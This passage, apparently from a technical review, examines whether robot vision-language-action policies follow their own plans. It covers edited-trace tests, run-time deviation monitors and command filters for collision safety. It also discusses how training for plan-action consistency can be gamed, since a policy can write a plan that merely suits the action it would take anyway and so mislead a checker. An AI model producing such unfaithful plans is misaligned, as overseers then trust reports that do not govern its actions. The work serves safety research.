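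A drawn area stays where it is when the laptop moves. If the person also writes "laptop", a vision model can find the laptop again and move the area with it.

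## Testing whether the actions follow the plan

On the desk, path A keeps the mug away from the hand and outside the area above the laptop, but only if the arm follows it. Comparing the planned and executed paths shows whether they matched on a particular run, but not whether a different plan would have changed how the arm moved. Testing that requires changing the plan and seeing what the arm does.

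### Helpful plans, matching plans and faithful plans

Foutter and colleagues call written reasoning functional if it improves a policy's decisions, whether or not it is faithful. The clearest evidence that reasoning can be functional without being faithful comes from models that write it after the action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenVLA to do this on simulated manipulation tasks. The model succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 67.1% when it wrote the reasoning first and 62.0% for a baseline without reasoning. Text written after an action can't have influenced that action, so the reasoning must have helped by improving what the model learned in training.

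A plan can also match the movement without causing it. Adherence measures only how closely the executed path matches the planned one. Adherence can be nearly perfect even when a model computes the planned path and the action separately, because the model learned both from the same recordings.

Adherence still has some value to a checker, because a trace can predict the arm's path without causing it. If traces have matched the path in thousands of similar scenes, the next trace is a decent prediction, at least in a familiar scene.

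If the trace has no influence on the arm, though, asking for a new one can make things worse. Suppose that in one scene the arm will carry the mug over the laptop whatever the trace shows, and 90% of the model's traces show the crossing. The checker rejects those traces and allows five attempts. There is then a 41% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>) that the model writes a trace without the crossing, the checker passes it, and the arm carries the mug over the laptop anyway. In logs from before the checker was installed, the trace would have matched the arm's motion 90% of the time in this scene.

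Foutter and colleagues define faithfulness by what happens when someone overwrites the plan. For a plan with a single stage, their condition becomes

*p*(**a** | do(**τ** = **τ**′), *I*, *T*) = *p*(**a** | **τ**′)

where **a** is the action, *I* the image and *T* the instruction, and do(**τ** = **τ**′) means that someone has replaced the model's plan **τ** with **τ**′. The right-hand side contains neither the image nor the instruction, so these can influence the action only through the plan. In their driving example, replacing the decision to keep to the lane with a decision to turn right must produce a right turn, even if the camera image favours staying in the lane.

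This is stricter than necessary for a robot arm. A five-point trace leaves out height, grip and wrist angle, so the arm has to get these from the image. The arm passes a geometric check if its path across the image follows the new trace and it uses the image only for what the trace leaves out.

### Why agreement in the logs is not enough

The policies that Foutter and colleagues studied drive cars and reason in text. Each writes a description of the scene, a justification and a driving decision, and then outputs a path. The researchers check five pairs for consistency:

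- the image and the description
- the description and the justification
- the justification and the decision
- the decision and the path
- the justification and the path

If *R*<sub>i</sub> is 1 when pair *i* is consistent and 0 when it isn't, the score for the whole run is

*F* = *R*<sub>1</sub> · *R*<sub>2</sub> · *R*<sub>3</sub> · *R*<sub>4</sub> · *R*<sub>5</sub>

so a single contradiction makes it zero.

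A faithful policy provably always scores 1, provided that whoever judges the pairs makes no mistakes. A low score is therefore evidence against faithfulness, but a high score doesn't prove it, because a policy can write a perfectly consistent account and compute its action some other way.

In their experiments, the VLM Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the pairs. It agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. The table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, which the training data didn't cover.

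| Training | Mean path error | Decision fits the path | All five pairs consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 6.12 m | 60.1% | 27.7% |
| Added reward for an accurate path | 4.17 m | 73.6% | 43.4% |
| Added reward for an accurate path and consistency | 4.32 m | 82.5% | 61.4% |

For the last row, a smaller VLM called Pinocchio, trained on Gemini's judgements, supplied the consistency reward.

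Rewarding only the accuracy of the path raised consistency by almost 16 points, although the reward did not depend on the text. A more accurate path may match the road better and so agree more often with any text that describes the road correctly, even if neither influences the other.

If training rewards consistency directly, the model can earn the reward by writing text that suits the action it would have produced anyway. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a fully consistent policy might still bypass its reasoning. Consistency scores are still useful as a warning, since nearly four in ten runs of their best policy contained a contradiction.

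They also added hazards, such as a falling cyclist, to 66 driving images to test how policies react. Their policy recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of scenes, which they describe as 1.6 times the rate of the best alternative. That is about five scenes against three, which is too few to support the comparison. The test also changes the image and not the plan, so the hazard could affect the text and the path separately, without the path depending on the text.

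For a spatial plan, the nearest equivalent of the consistency score is the distance between the trace and the gripper's path, projected into the same image. Logging this distance on every run takes little work and is worthwhile, because a large gap immediately reveals a problem.

### MolmoAct's two-bowl test

Lee and colleagues came closer to the right kind of test by examining whether users could steer MolmoAct. They placed a clean and a dirty bowl in front of a real arm and gave an ambiguous instruction, such as "pick up the bowl". MolmoAct predicted a path to one bowl. A user then tried to redirect the arm to the other by drawing a trace on the camera image or rewording the instruction. Ten participants supplied the rewordings, such as "pick up the bowl with tissue". The researchers also tried to steer π<sub>0</sub>-FAST with words, and ran 15 trials for each combination.

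The published success rate of 75% for drawn traces is really an average progress score. A trial earned 0.5 for moving towards the right bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. The individual trials are more informative:

| Trials out of 15 | MolmoAct, drawn trace | MolmoAct, words | π<sub>0</sub>-FAST, words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headed for the right bowl | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Grasped it | 9 | 4 | 0 |
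| Lifted it | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Average progress | 75% | 41% | 13% |

The drawn trace clearly influenced the direction of movement. An arm that chose a bowl at random would head for the right one in at least 14 of 15 trials only about once in 2,000 runs of the test. But the arm lifted the right bowl in fewer than half of the trials, perhaps partly because it tends to drift in depth when following a drawn line.

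The 33-point lead over words is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuning prepared MolmoAct much better for drawn traces than for new wordings. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models with one fixed instruction for each bowl, then tested them on other wordings. In half of the demonstrations, the arm took an unusual route to the bowl, to help the model learn how lines relate to movements. A policy fine-tuned only on ordinary demonstrations might follow a drawn line less closely.

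The test's main limitation for checking plans is that MolmoAct writes no trace of its own while a user is steering. The test shows that a line painted on the image can redirect the arm, but it does not show that the trace coordinates the model writes as tokens drive its actions.

Overwriting the tokens of the model's own trace so that they lead to the other bowl, then letting the model generate its action, would address this with a small change to the experiment. Lee and colleagues report no such test. The studies described below edit text, block connections inside a network or change the instruction, but none of them removes, shifts or swaps a predicted trace. This evidence therefore doesn't show how far a VLA's own trace determines its motion.

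### Rewriting the text before the action

Several researchers have altered or shortened a model's written reasoning before it acts. Their results may not hold for coordinates, but they show what a good test looks like and how much models can vary.

#### DeepThinkVLA and Alpamayo 1.5

DeepThinkVLA writes its reasoning, then outputs a chunk of ten actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Stanford researchers replaced this reasoning in various ways and ran the same 100 simulated episodes with each replacement.

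| Text given to the model | Success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Statements about holding an object inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Action choices inverted, such as "grasp" to "release" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

With 100 episodes, the test could miss a real difference of up to about 10 points. The results still suggest that the arm doesn't follow its text. If it did, changing "grasp" to "release" should ruin almost any task, but the success rate was slightly higher than with the original text.

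The text had some effect on the gripper commands, but gibberish changed them more often than inverting the action choices did. Some of the changes may be differences in timing, since a small deviation early in a run can shift when the gripper closes.

The researchers also compared the model's statements about grasping and releasing with the movement of the robot's fingers. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved no more than 2 mm in the rest. The contradictions are more worrying than the lack of movement, because an arm can still be on its way to an object when the chunk ends. When the stated action was a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

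The same study found a much stronger link in Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA for driving. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model's text mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight. When the researchers replaced this with text that identified the arrow and called for a stop, the car slowed down, and the error of the best of six predicted paths fell from 8.83 m to 2.02 m.

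This is the only full substitution they describe for Alpamayo. They also steered its text towards correct statements word by word, without changing the policy. On the 300 hardest of 888 simulated drives, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total slowing that followed them nearly tripled. The share of drives with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The same method raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip from 69.3% to 90.2%, but DeepThinkVLA's success rate hardly changed (78.9% to 78.3%).

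Both models produce text before acting, so the order of their outputs can't explain the difference. Evidence that one model follows its plan doesn't show that another does, so each model has to be tested separately.

#### A direction and a path

The text's influence can also depend on the kind of output. Lin and colleagues trained driving models on two tasks, choosing a direction and generating a path of waypoints to a target. They replaced the reasoning with unrelated text or kept the model's own text and randomly inverted its direction words. The table uses the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 100% is perfect.

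| Reasoning given to the model | F1 score for direction | Mean path error |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 72.1% | 1.83 m |
| Its own, with direction words inverted | 16.8% | 1.88 m |
| Unrelated text | 11.8% | 2.00 m |

In Lin and colleagues' results, the direction score collapsed, while the path error grew by only 5 to 17 cm. This contradicts their description of the damage to path and direction as comparable.

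Another of their measures shows the same contrast. They blanked out the reasoning and recorded how far the logarithm of the correct answer's probability fell:

*c*<sub>r</sub> = log *p*(answer | image, prompt, reasoning) − log *p*(answer | image, prompt, blank)

The average was 1.81 for directions and 0.09 for paths. With natural logarithms, this means the correct answer became about 6 times less likely for directions and about 1.1 times for paths.

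The model can copy a direction from its reasoning because a direction is a word, but a path consists of numbers that the reasoning probably doesn't contain. A visual trace does contain numbers, so it might control the motion more tightly than text does. The model still can't simply copy those numbers, because they are positions in an image, while the motor commands are movements of the gripper or joints. Experiments on text can't show whether the benefit of having numbers outweighs the difficulty of converting them.

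#### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, stopped the reasoning early instead of rewriting it. Their models write a series of steps, including the task, a plan, the current subtask and a list of visible objects, before each action. The researchers forced the model to output an action *A*<sub>i</sub> after only the first *i* steps, and compared it with the action *A* that it produced after all of them:

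*AF*<sub>i</sub> = |*A*<sub>i</sub> − *A*|<sub>1</sub>

The subscript 1 means that the measure adds up the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two actions. If the early action has a sideways shift of 0.1, the final action has one of 0.4, and the actions are otherwise identical, the result is 0.3. A larger value means that the later steps changed the action more.

The value was notably low when the model wrote no reasoning, so its action was similar with or without reasoning. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they started from OpenVLA, which acts without reasoning. The model probably kept its ability to go straight from image to action after the new training.

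The fastest version updates the reasoning in the background while the robot keeps acting. It succeeded 77.5% of the time across four groups of simulated tasks, compared with 70.3% for the original method. But the reasoning can lag behind the robot's actions, so a checker could be comparing those actions with an outdated plan.

This measure can show that the text affects the action, but not that the arm does what the text describes. DeepThinkVLA's actions changed when its text became gibberish, and such a change would count as a sign of faithfulness under this measure.

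### Routes that bypass the plan

A network that writes a plan can still have connections that let it act without using the plan. Two studies of π<sub>0.5</sub>, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, show how easy it is to miss such connections. In both studies, the model received images and an instruction and wrote no plan.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a simulated scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. The arm went for the object from the scene's usual task in 86.5% of trials and for the requested object in only 13.0%. Yet a simple classifier could identify the requested object from the model's internal values with high accuracy. A trace decoded from such values could therefore point to the right object while the arm reached for the wrong one.

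The model did respond to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, success on the original tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. As with DeepThinkVLA, changing the words affected the behaviour but didn't reliably redirect it.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another one. The arm usually went to where the requested object had been in training. By a strict count, it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials.

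They then blocked some of the connections that carry information from one part of the network to another. The instruction can reach the action directly or through the image, when the network uses the object's name to locate the object. The arm never reached the moved object when they blocked the route through the image, but it did in 64 of 200 trials when they blocked the direct route. The direct route had therefore been pulling the arm towards the old position.

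When the objects were in their usual places, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Testing only in familiar scenes would have made this route seem to matter little.

The same study gives a reason to distrust attention maps, which show how strongly one part of a network draws on another. In π<sub>0.5</sub>, attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position in the image, but the arm still usually went to the old position. Strong attention to a trace would therefore be weak evidence that the trace controls the arm.

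The two studies' results differ somewhat on where the arm goes. Jiang and colleagues found that it went to the scene's usual object. When Zhang and colleagues changed the request, it mostly went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. The choice of scenes may explain the difference, since the usual object can be in that same place.

A VLA that writes a trace could still choose its action directly from the image and the instruction. In a familiar scene, all three suggest the same movement, so the arm might match the trace perfectly even if the VLA doesn't use it. Removing the trace might also change nothing, even if the arm normally follows it. A useful test therefore has to supply a trace that conflicts with the movement suggested by the image and the instruction.

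### Shifting the trace and measuring the motion

The following test is for a model that writes a trace before acting. MolmoAct is a convenient candidate because its weights are public, so anyone can overwrite its trace.

1. Fix the camera image and the instruction, and let the model write its depth map, trace and action.
2. Shift the trace sideways, but leave its first point in place, because that point marks where the gripper is now.
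3. Feed the edited trace back as if the model had written it, with the same depth map, and let the model generate a new action.
4. Run both actions in a simulator from the same starting state, and project the gripper's paths into the image.
5. Calculate how much of the trace's shift appears in the motion.

If the trace shifts by Δ**τ** at some point and the gripper's path shifts by Δ**p** at the matching point, both in pixels, the share is

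*s* = (Δ**p** · Δ**τ**) / |Δ**τ**|²

A share near 1 means the motion follows the trace, and a share near 0 means the trace barely affects the motion. A negative share means the arm moves in the opposite direction. If the trace moves 80 pixels to the right and the path moves 12, *s* = 12 × 80 / 80² = 0.15.

With a share of 0.15, correcting a plan would be nearly useless, because a checker that redraws the path 10 cm further from the laptop would add only 1.5 cm of real clearance. Very different behaviours can also produce an average of 0.15. The arm might cover 15% of the shift every time, or it might follow the trace completely in 15% of trials and not at all in the others, so it is better to report every trial.

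#### Matching the trace to the action chunk

A trace usually extends much further ahead than an action chunk, so the tester has to compare the planned path and the motion at the same moment. On a task with 112 steps, the points of a five-point trace are 28 steps apart, but a fine-tuned MolmoAct outputs only eight actions before it plans again. If the tester moves the second point by 80 pixels, the planned path at the end of the chunk moves by only about 80 × 8 / 28 ≈ 23 pixels. If the motion at that moment shifts by 12 pixels, it has made about 0.52 of the planned shift. Dividing by the full 80 pixels would wrongly give 0.15.

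To test a whole movement, the tester must overwrite each new trace with the rest of the shifted path. The camera images will differ between the two runs as soon as the arm takes a different route. This version therefore measures the overall effect of a corrected plan, while the single-chunk version isolates the effect of the trace.

#### Choosing where to shift it

The end of a trace usually lies on an object. If the tester moves that end to a bare part of the table, the arm may go to the object anyway, and the low share may reflect a sensible correction. A shift in the middle of the trace, where the arm moves through free space, is easier to interpret. Testing shifts of several sizes, such as 20, 40 and 80 pixels, would show whether the model follows small shifts but not large ones.

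The result describes movement across the image only, so a tester should record changes in depth separately.

#### Controls

A shifted trace is unusual input, which can disrupt a network regardless of what the trace shows. Four controls help distinguish this disruption from the trace's real influence on the actions.

- **The original trace.** Feeding it back several times shows how much the motion varies by itself. If the path varies by 10 pixels between identical runs, a 12-pixel shift in a single run means little.
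- **A blank trace.** This shows what the arm does without a trace. Cutting the trace to one point isn't neutral for MolmoAct, because a single point marks the end of the episode in its training data. It is better to leave the trace out, or to block the connections through which the action tokens read it, though the model may not be used to that either.
- **A scrambled trace.** This has the same points in a different order, apart from the first. It shows whether the order of the route matters or only the presence of certain coordinates.
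- **A borrowed trace.** This comes from the same scene with a different instruction, such as picking up the other bowl. It is probably the most informative control, because it looks normal and leads to a definite place.

| Trace given to the model | Arm follows the trace | Arm doesn't use the trace | Trace only disturbs the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Path shifts the same way | No change | Path changes in no consistent direction |
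| Blank | No clear route | No change | Path changes |
| Scrambled | Visits the points in the new order | No change | Changes about as much as with the shifted trace |
| Borrowed | Goes to the other bowl | Goes to the requested bowl | Goes to the requested bowl or to neither |

DeepThinkVLA's results with altered text look most like the last column. A tester who tried only gibberish and saw the gripper commands change might have concluded that the text controlled the arm.

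A similar test works for depth tokens. The tester can raise part of the table by a few centimetres in the depth map, encode the altered map with the network that produced the training tokens, and see whether the gripper stops higher. For MolmoAct2-Think, the edit should cover a whole region, because training with random errors taught the model to tolerate a few wrong tokens.

### How many trials are enough

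Even if the arm follows the edited trace in all 60 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 5%, because a policy that fails 5% of the time has a 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.046 probability of completing 60 independent trials without a failure. At that failure rate, a robot that does 20 tasks a day would depart from its plan about once a day.

As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 such trials, and below 0.1% about 3,000. Lee and colleagues ran 15 trials with drawn traces, and in one of them the arm didn't head for the right bowl. At the same confidence level, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 28%.

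These figures assume that the trials are independent. Sixty frames from one recording share the same objects, lighting and camera position, so they count for little more than a single trial. A simulator makes thousands of varied trials practical, but some trials on the real arm are still needed to confirm that the simulated results are correct.

The tester should define a failure before starting, for example as a path that strays more than 3 cm from the edited trace. The scenes should include moved objects, clutter and unfamiliar layouts, because the shortcut in π<sub>0.5</sub> hardly showed when everything was in its usual place. Fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the link between plan and action, so the tester should repeat the test whenever the model is retrained.

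## Holding the actions to the plan

If tests show that a policy only partly follows its trace, the surest remedy is to stop using the policy for the part of the movement that the trace describes. Other methods keep the policy in control but limit its inputs, select among its outputs, change its training, or stop the robot when it leaves the path.

### Letting a motion planner carry out the path

A conventional motion planner computes the whole arm's motion in advance and avoids every known obstacle, so a checker can test the planned motion of the elbow and the load as well as that of the gripper.

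Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *SkipVLA*, split each task between a planner and a VLA. To put a block in a box, their system works as follows:

1. Vision software uses a depth camera to fit 3D boxes around the objects.
2. A small network reads the VLA's internal values and selects the object to go to.
3. The planner moves the gripper to a point above that object.
4. The VLA takes over and grasps the block.
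5. When the gripper closes, the planner carries the block to a point above the box, and the VLA places it.

Across three tasks on a real arm, π<sub>0.5</sub> completed 52 of 60 trials alone and 57 with the planner. MolmoAct2 improved from 45 to 50 with the planner, and its average time to put one block in a box fell from 47 to 19 seconds. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that small errors on the way to an object leave a VLA in an unfamiliar position, whereas the planner brings it to a familiar one. They measured success, time and energy but not collisions, so the trials don't show how much safer the combination is.

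The planner can't do the whole task, because contact is hard to plan. A mug may slide when a finger touches it, and a VLA can react to that, unlike a fixed path. Gu and colleagues saw the same weakness when a planner that followed their generated paths exactly picked up fewer objects than RT-Trajectory did. SkipVLA therefore gives the VLA control near the objects, where the arm no longer has to follow the checked path. SkipVLA handles only picking and placing, because it switches back to the planner when the gripper opens or closes, and a task like wiping a counter has no such signal.

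### Hiding the task from the controller

When a learned controller has to make the whole movement, a developer can give it the plan but not the task instruction, as Chen and colleagues did. For a given image and trace, the controller's behaviour can't depend on how the instruction was worded, which makes it easier to test. But the controller also loses useful information. A trace from the table to the dish rack doesn't show whether the mug is full, so the controller is less likely to keep it level.

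### Choosing among several action chunks

A VLA that generates actions with some randomness can produce several different movements for the same plan. Wu and colleagues, whose *Do What You Say* described the arm that grasped cream cheese instead of soup, use this variety to find a movement that fits:

1. The VLA writes a plan for the next subtask, such as picking up the soup.
2. It generates ten action sequences for that plan.
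3. Each sequence runs in its own copy of the simulator until the VLA is ready to write another plan.
4. GPT-4o compares the written plan with images of the starting scene and the predicted final scene, and accepts or rejects the sequence.
5. The robot executes the first sequence that GPT-4o accepts.

The table gives success rates for models trained on the largest of the team's three datasets.

| Test | VLA alone | With selection |
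|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar skills | 38% | 53% |

Selection helps only if at least one of the ten sequences is right. If each has a 30% chance of being right, at least one will be right 97% of the time, but if each has a 1% chance, that falls to less than 10%. With the smallest training dataset, selection didn't help with new combinations of skills (18% without it and 16% with it).

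Going from one sequence to ten raised the average computing time per step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. Some waits were much longer than the average, because each GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds in the background. A real arm couldn't start until a sequence passed, so it would probably pause before every subtask, though a faster VLM would shorten the pause. The arm would also need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of the scene to predict outcomes, and neither would be as accurate as a copy of the simulator that runs the test.

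The method has a more basic gap as a safety check because GPT-4o is shown only the start and end of a movement, not the route. It would pass a sequence that swings the soup past someone's face before setting it down in the basket. Even if GPT-4o were shown the route, the plans are text and contain no route to compare it with.

With a spatial plan, a program could compare each chunk's path with the trace and keep the closest chunk, using simple arithmetic instead of a VLM query. This comparison wouldn't show whether the gripper will pick up the right object, so the outcome check would still be useful for grasps. If no chunk comes close enough to the trace, the robot should stop.

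### Rewarding agreement during training

Developers can also train a policy to make its plan and its action agree, as Foutter and colleagues did for driving with their Pinocchio reward. For a visual trace, the obvious choice is a reward that increases as the gripper's path gets closer to the trace.

As with written reasoning, the policy can earn that reward by drawing the route the arm was going to take anyway. A checker could then use the trace to veto a movement, but the training would not have taught the arm to follow a safer route drawn in its place.

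To reward a policy for depending on its plan, training has to change the plan. A developer could shift the trace in a simulator, let the policy act and reward it for following the shifted version. Foutter and colleagues tried a related reward for written reasoning, based on swapping in stored alternatives. With this reward, the policy's reasoning was fully consistent in 43.9% of the German driving scenes, compared with 43.4% with a reward for path accuracy alone. The swaps may still have made the action depend more on the reasoning, but confirming that would require an edited-plan test.

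### Stopping the robot when it leaves the path

A run-time monitor can back up any of these methods. Before the robot runs an action chunk, the monitor calculates where the commands will take the gripper and compares those positions with the checked path.

If the gripper is at **p**<sub>0</sub> and **a**<sub>i</sub> is the displacement in the *i*-th command, its position after *k* commands is

**p**<sub>k</sub> = **p**<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i=1…k</sub> **a**<sub>i</sub>

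The program first converts the model's outputs to real units, or to gripper positions if they are joint angles. The deviation is the distance from **p**<sub>k</sub> to the nearest point on the path.

Take a plan that goes straight ahead, with an allowed deviation of 30 mm. Each command moves the gripper 10 mm forward but also 5 mm to the left. After six commands the gripper is 30 mm off the path, exactly at the limit. The seventh would take it to 35 mm, so the robot stops before running it. In Python, with all lengths in millimetres:

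```python
def allowed_commands(start, commands, path, limit=30):
    position = start
    for k, step in enumerate(commands):
        position = position + step
        if distance_to_path(position, path) > limit:
            return commands[:k]
    return commands
```

At 20 commands per second, this gripper travels at about 0.22 m/s and needs about 3 cm to stop, using the same braking rate as the earlier calculation of distances from people. The monitor detects at the start of the chunk that the seventh command will fail, so it can begin braking almost three commands before the limit.

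#### Where the limit comes from

The allowed deviation is the path's clearance minus the distance the rule requires and the margin for errors. If a path passes 16 cm from the laptop, the rule requires 10 cm, and the margin for errors in calibration, obstacle depth and tracking is 3 cm, the gripper may stray by 3 cm.

A monitor therefore makes a learned controller easier to check. The earlier error budget required about 22 cm of planned clearance, mostly to cover prediction errors. If the monitor stops the arm at 3 cm, 16 cm of planned clearance is enough.

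#### Drift and other gaps

Each sum should start from the gripper's measured position, or tracking errors will build up unnoticed. Every path used in the comparison also has to pass the obstacle test, including each new one written during the task. MolmoAct writes a new trace after every chunk of eight actions, starting from wherever the gripper is. If each command drifts by 3 mm, the gripper strays only 24 mm from each new trace and never triggers the monitor, but after five chunks it can be 12 cm from the first trace.

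If the plan is a 2D trace, the monitor can project the summed positions into the image and measure the deviation in pixels. In the kitchen image, 30 mm at a distance of 1 m is 18 pixels. This check can't detect drift towards or away from the camera.

The robot can tip the mug or open the gripper without leaving the path, so these actions need their own limits. The elbow also needs a separate check.

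*Progress Probes P²* (2026) groups run-time monitors by whether they use the camera images, the VLA's internal values or its output actions. A deviation monitor uses the actions, so it would not detect a failed grasp if the empty gripper kept to the path. It can help to also run a monitor that uses the images or internal values.

### Checking the motor commands instead

Some researchers run the safety check on the robot's commands and leave the plan out of it. The commands determine how the robot moves, so a program that filters them can work even if the trace doesn't affect the arm or the model writes no trace.

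Their usual tool is a control barrier function, which measures how much room the robot has left before it breaks a rule. For a clearance rule, this is

*B* = clearance − required clearance

*B* is positive while the robot obeys the rule and negative once it has broken it. The filter also limits how fast *B* can shrink. From one command to the next, it requires

*B*<sub>next</sub> ≥ (1 − *γ*) · *B*<sub>now</sub>

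where *γ* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If the gripper is 6 cm from a glass and the rule requires 1 cm, *B* is 5 cm. With *γ* = 0.2, at least 4 cm has to remain after the next command, so the gripper may approach by 1 cm, then by 0.8 cm, and so on. It slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the limit.

If the VLA's command breaks this condition, the filter replaces it with the closest one that doesn't. Otherwise, the filter leaves the command unchanged. For example, if the VLA commands a move of 3 cm towards the glass and 2 cm sideways, the gripper would move roughly 1 cm towards the glass and still 2 cm sideways.

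#### AEGIS and SafeLIBERO

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) introduces a filter of this kind called AEGIS. A VLM reads the instruction and identifies the object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the image and uses measured depth to locate it in 3D. AEGIS fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the end effector, then corrects the command as needed to keep the two ellipsoids apart. Solving for the corrected command takes about 0.36 milliseconds, a small fraction of the time the VLA needs.

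To test it, they made SafeLIBERO, which adds obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. Each task has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the robot's way. Each version has 50 episodes, for 1,600 in total.

Hu and colleagues prove that the end effector won't hit the obstacle if AEGIS picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the end effector and the obstacle. Either condition can fail. AEGIS sometimes chose the wrong obstacle or misjudged its position. To remove stray points, it also discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre, which can cut off real parts of the object. It protects only the end effector, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

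#### Correcting the whole chunk

A filter that checks only one command ahead reacts late. It may stop the gripper directly in front of an obstacle, where every command towards the target breaks the condition, so the robot stays stuck.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects a whole chunk while the model is still producing it. The base model, π<sub>0.5</sub>, uses flow matching to refine random numbers into ten actions over ten rounds. After each round, a program adds up the displacements to get the path, applies the barrier condition to every position along it, and makes the smallest change to the chunk that satisfies the condition. The next round starts from the corrected chunk, so the model can adapt the rest of the movement to the correction, and the arm begins to turn while the obstacle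 is still some way off.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adds a detour when a chunk's summed commands lead into an obstacle. The program proposes one route to the left and one to the right, each with three waypoints: the start of the detour, a point past the obstacle, and a point back on the original path. It picks the better route and pulls the commands towards its waypoints, while the barrier condition still applies to every command.

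All the results in the table are for π<sub>0.5</sub>. An episode can count as completed even if the robot hit something on the way.

| Experiment | Method | No collision | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | No filter | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, no rotation | AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| Hu and colleagues, with rotation | No filter | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Hu and colleagues, with rotation | AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
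| English and colleagues | Constrained flow matching | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Park, Hong and colleagues | AEGIS | 64.7% | 62.8% |
| Park, Hong and colleagues | Route-guided repair | 69.1% | 65.0% |

AEGIS clearly prevents many collisions, but the differences between the filters are harder to trust. English and colleagues compare their method with the AEGIS results for movement without rotation. AEGIS had to find the obstacle with cameras, while their method got its position from the simulator, which probably explains some of their lead. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to find the glass itself, and the errors in lifting and depth would return.

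Park, Hong and colleagues ran only ten episodes per task version, and their gain over AEGIS was about 14 more collision-free episodes out of 320, which chance could easily produce. The share of episodes that were both successful and collision-free rose from 47.2% to 49.7%, so even with a filter and a detour, the robot still failed the task or hit something about half the time.

A filter that covers only the end effector can also let a carried object hit something. *VLPSA* (2026) describes one that covers the whole arm and the held object, though its simulated tests also use correct obstacle labels instead of a VLM's answers.

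### What a plan adds to a filter

Filtering the commands is the better final safeguard, because it works even when the plan doesn't match the robot's actions. But a chunk of commands covers far less of the task than a trace. At SafeLIBERO's 20 commands per second, the ten commands that English and colleagues correct cover half a second, or about 12 cm at 0.25 m/s. If a trace drawn at the start crosses the laptop, the robot can take another route instead of stopping at the edge of the keyboard with a full mug.

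A plan also lets a person see why the robot is about to make a particular move. If an arm heads for the cream cheese instead of the soup and doesn't come near an obstacle, a collision filter won't stop it, but a person who sees the trace end on the cream cheese can. If the filter does stop the robot, the plan helps explain why it was moving that way.

The two checks need much the same calculations, so a robot can run both. The plan check rejects bad routes early, and the filter handles commands that depart from an approved route. The filter should test commands for safety against the obstacle model, not the plan, because otherwise a mistake in the plan would weaken both checks.

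### Following a plan and recovering from a bad one

Holding a robot to its plan is harmful when the plan is wrong. If a trace ends 5 cm to the left of the mug, an arm that follows it exactly misses the mug. A learned controller might detect the mug and correct the error, but a monitor with a 3 cm limit on deviation from the trace would stop it. With planners no more accurate than 3D HAMSTER, this would happen often.

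The limit should therefore vary along the path. The same subtraction as before allows a deviation of 27 cm where the path passes 40 cm from the nearest obstacle, but only 3 cm beside the laptop. Close to the mug, the monitor could let the gripper leave the path at low speed, provided it stays clear of everything except the mug.

Larger corrections should go through a new plan. RT-Trajectory, for example, switched from a drawer's handle to its edge. A stricter system would first have stopped, requested a path to the edge and checked it. *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026) shows a similar recovery, though without a collision check. A small verifier monitors the camera feed while the robot executes a long chunk of actions. In one run it detected that the gripper had missed a bowl, so the system discarded the remaining actions and called the large VLA again. The second attempt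 succeeded. Without the verifier, the same model kept executing the old chunk. *CheckVLA* (2026) describes another system, which repairs a chunk partway through when execution deviates from a model's prediction.

Replanning takes time, and with a slow reasoning model the robot could pause for close to a second or longer. That is acceptable if it is holding a mug over an empty table, but less so if it is holding a pan over a flame.

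Safety corrections can make recovery harder. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the VLA then behaved erratically. On the long tasks with rotation, the success rate fell from 54.3% without AEGIS to 46.3% with it. English and colleagues' method completed 76.8% of the long tasks, against 43.8% for AEGIS without rotation. This fits their argument that corrections disrupt a model less when they are made during generation, although the simulator's obstacle positions may also have helped.

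A controller that follows traces could have the same problem when a path goes through unfamiliar positions. A checker that redraws a route should therefore keep it close to the original where possible, or use a motion planner for the unfamiliar stretch.

### When an approved plan goes out of date

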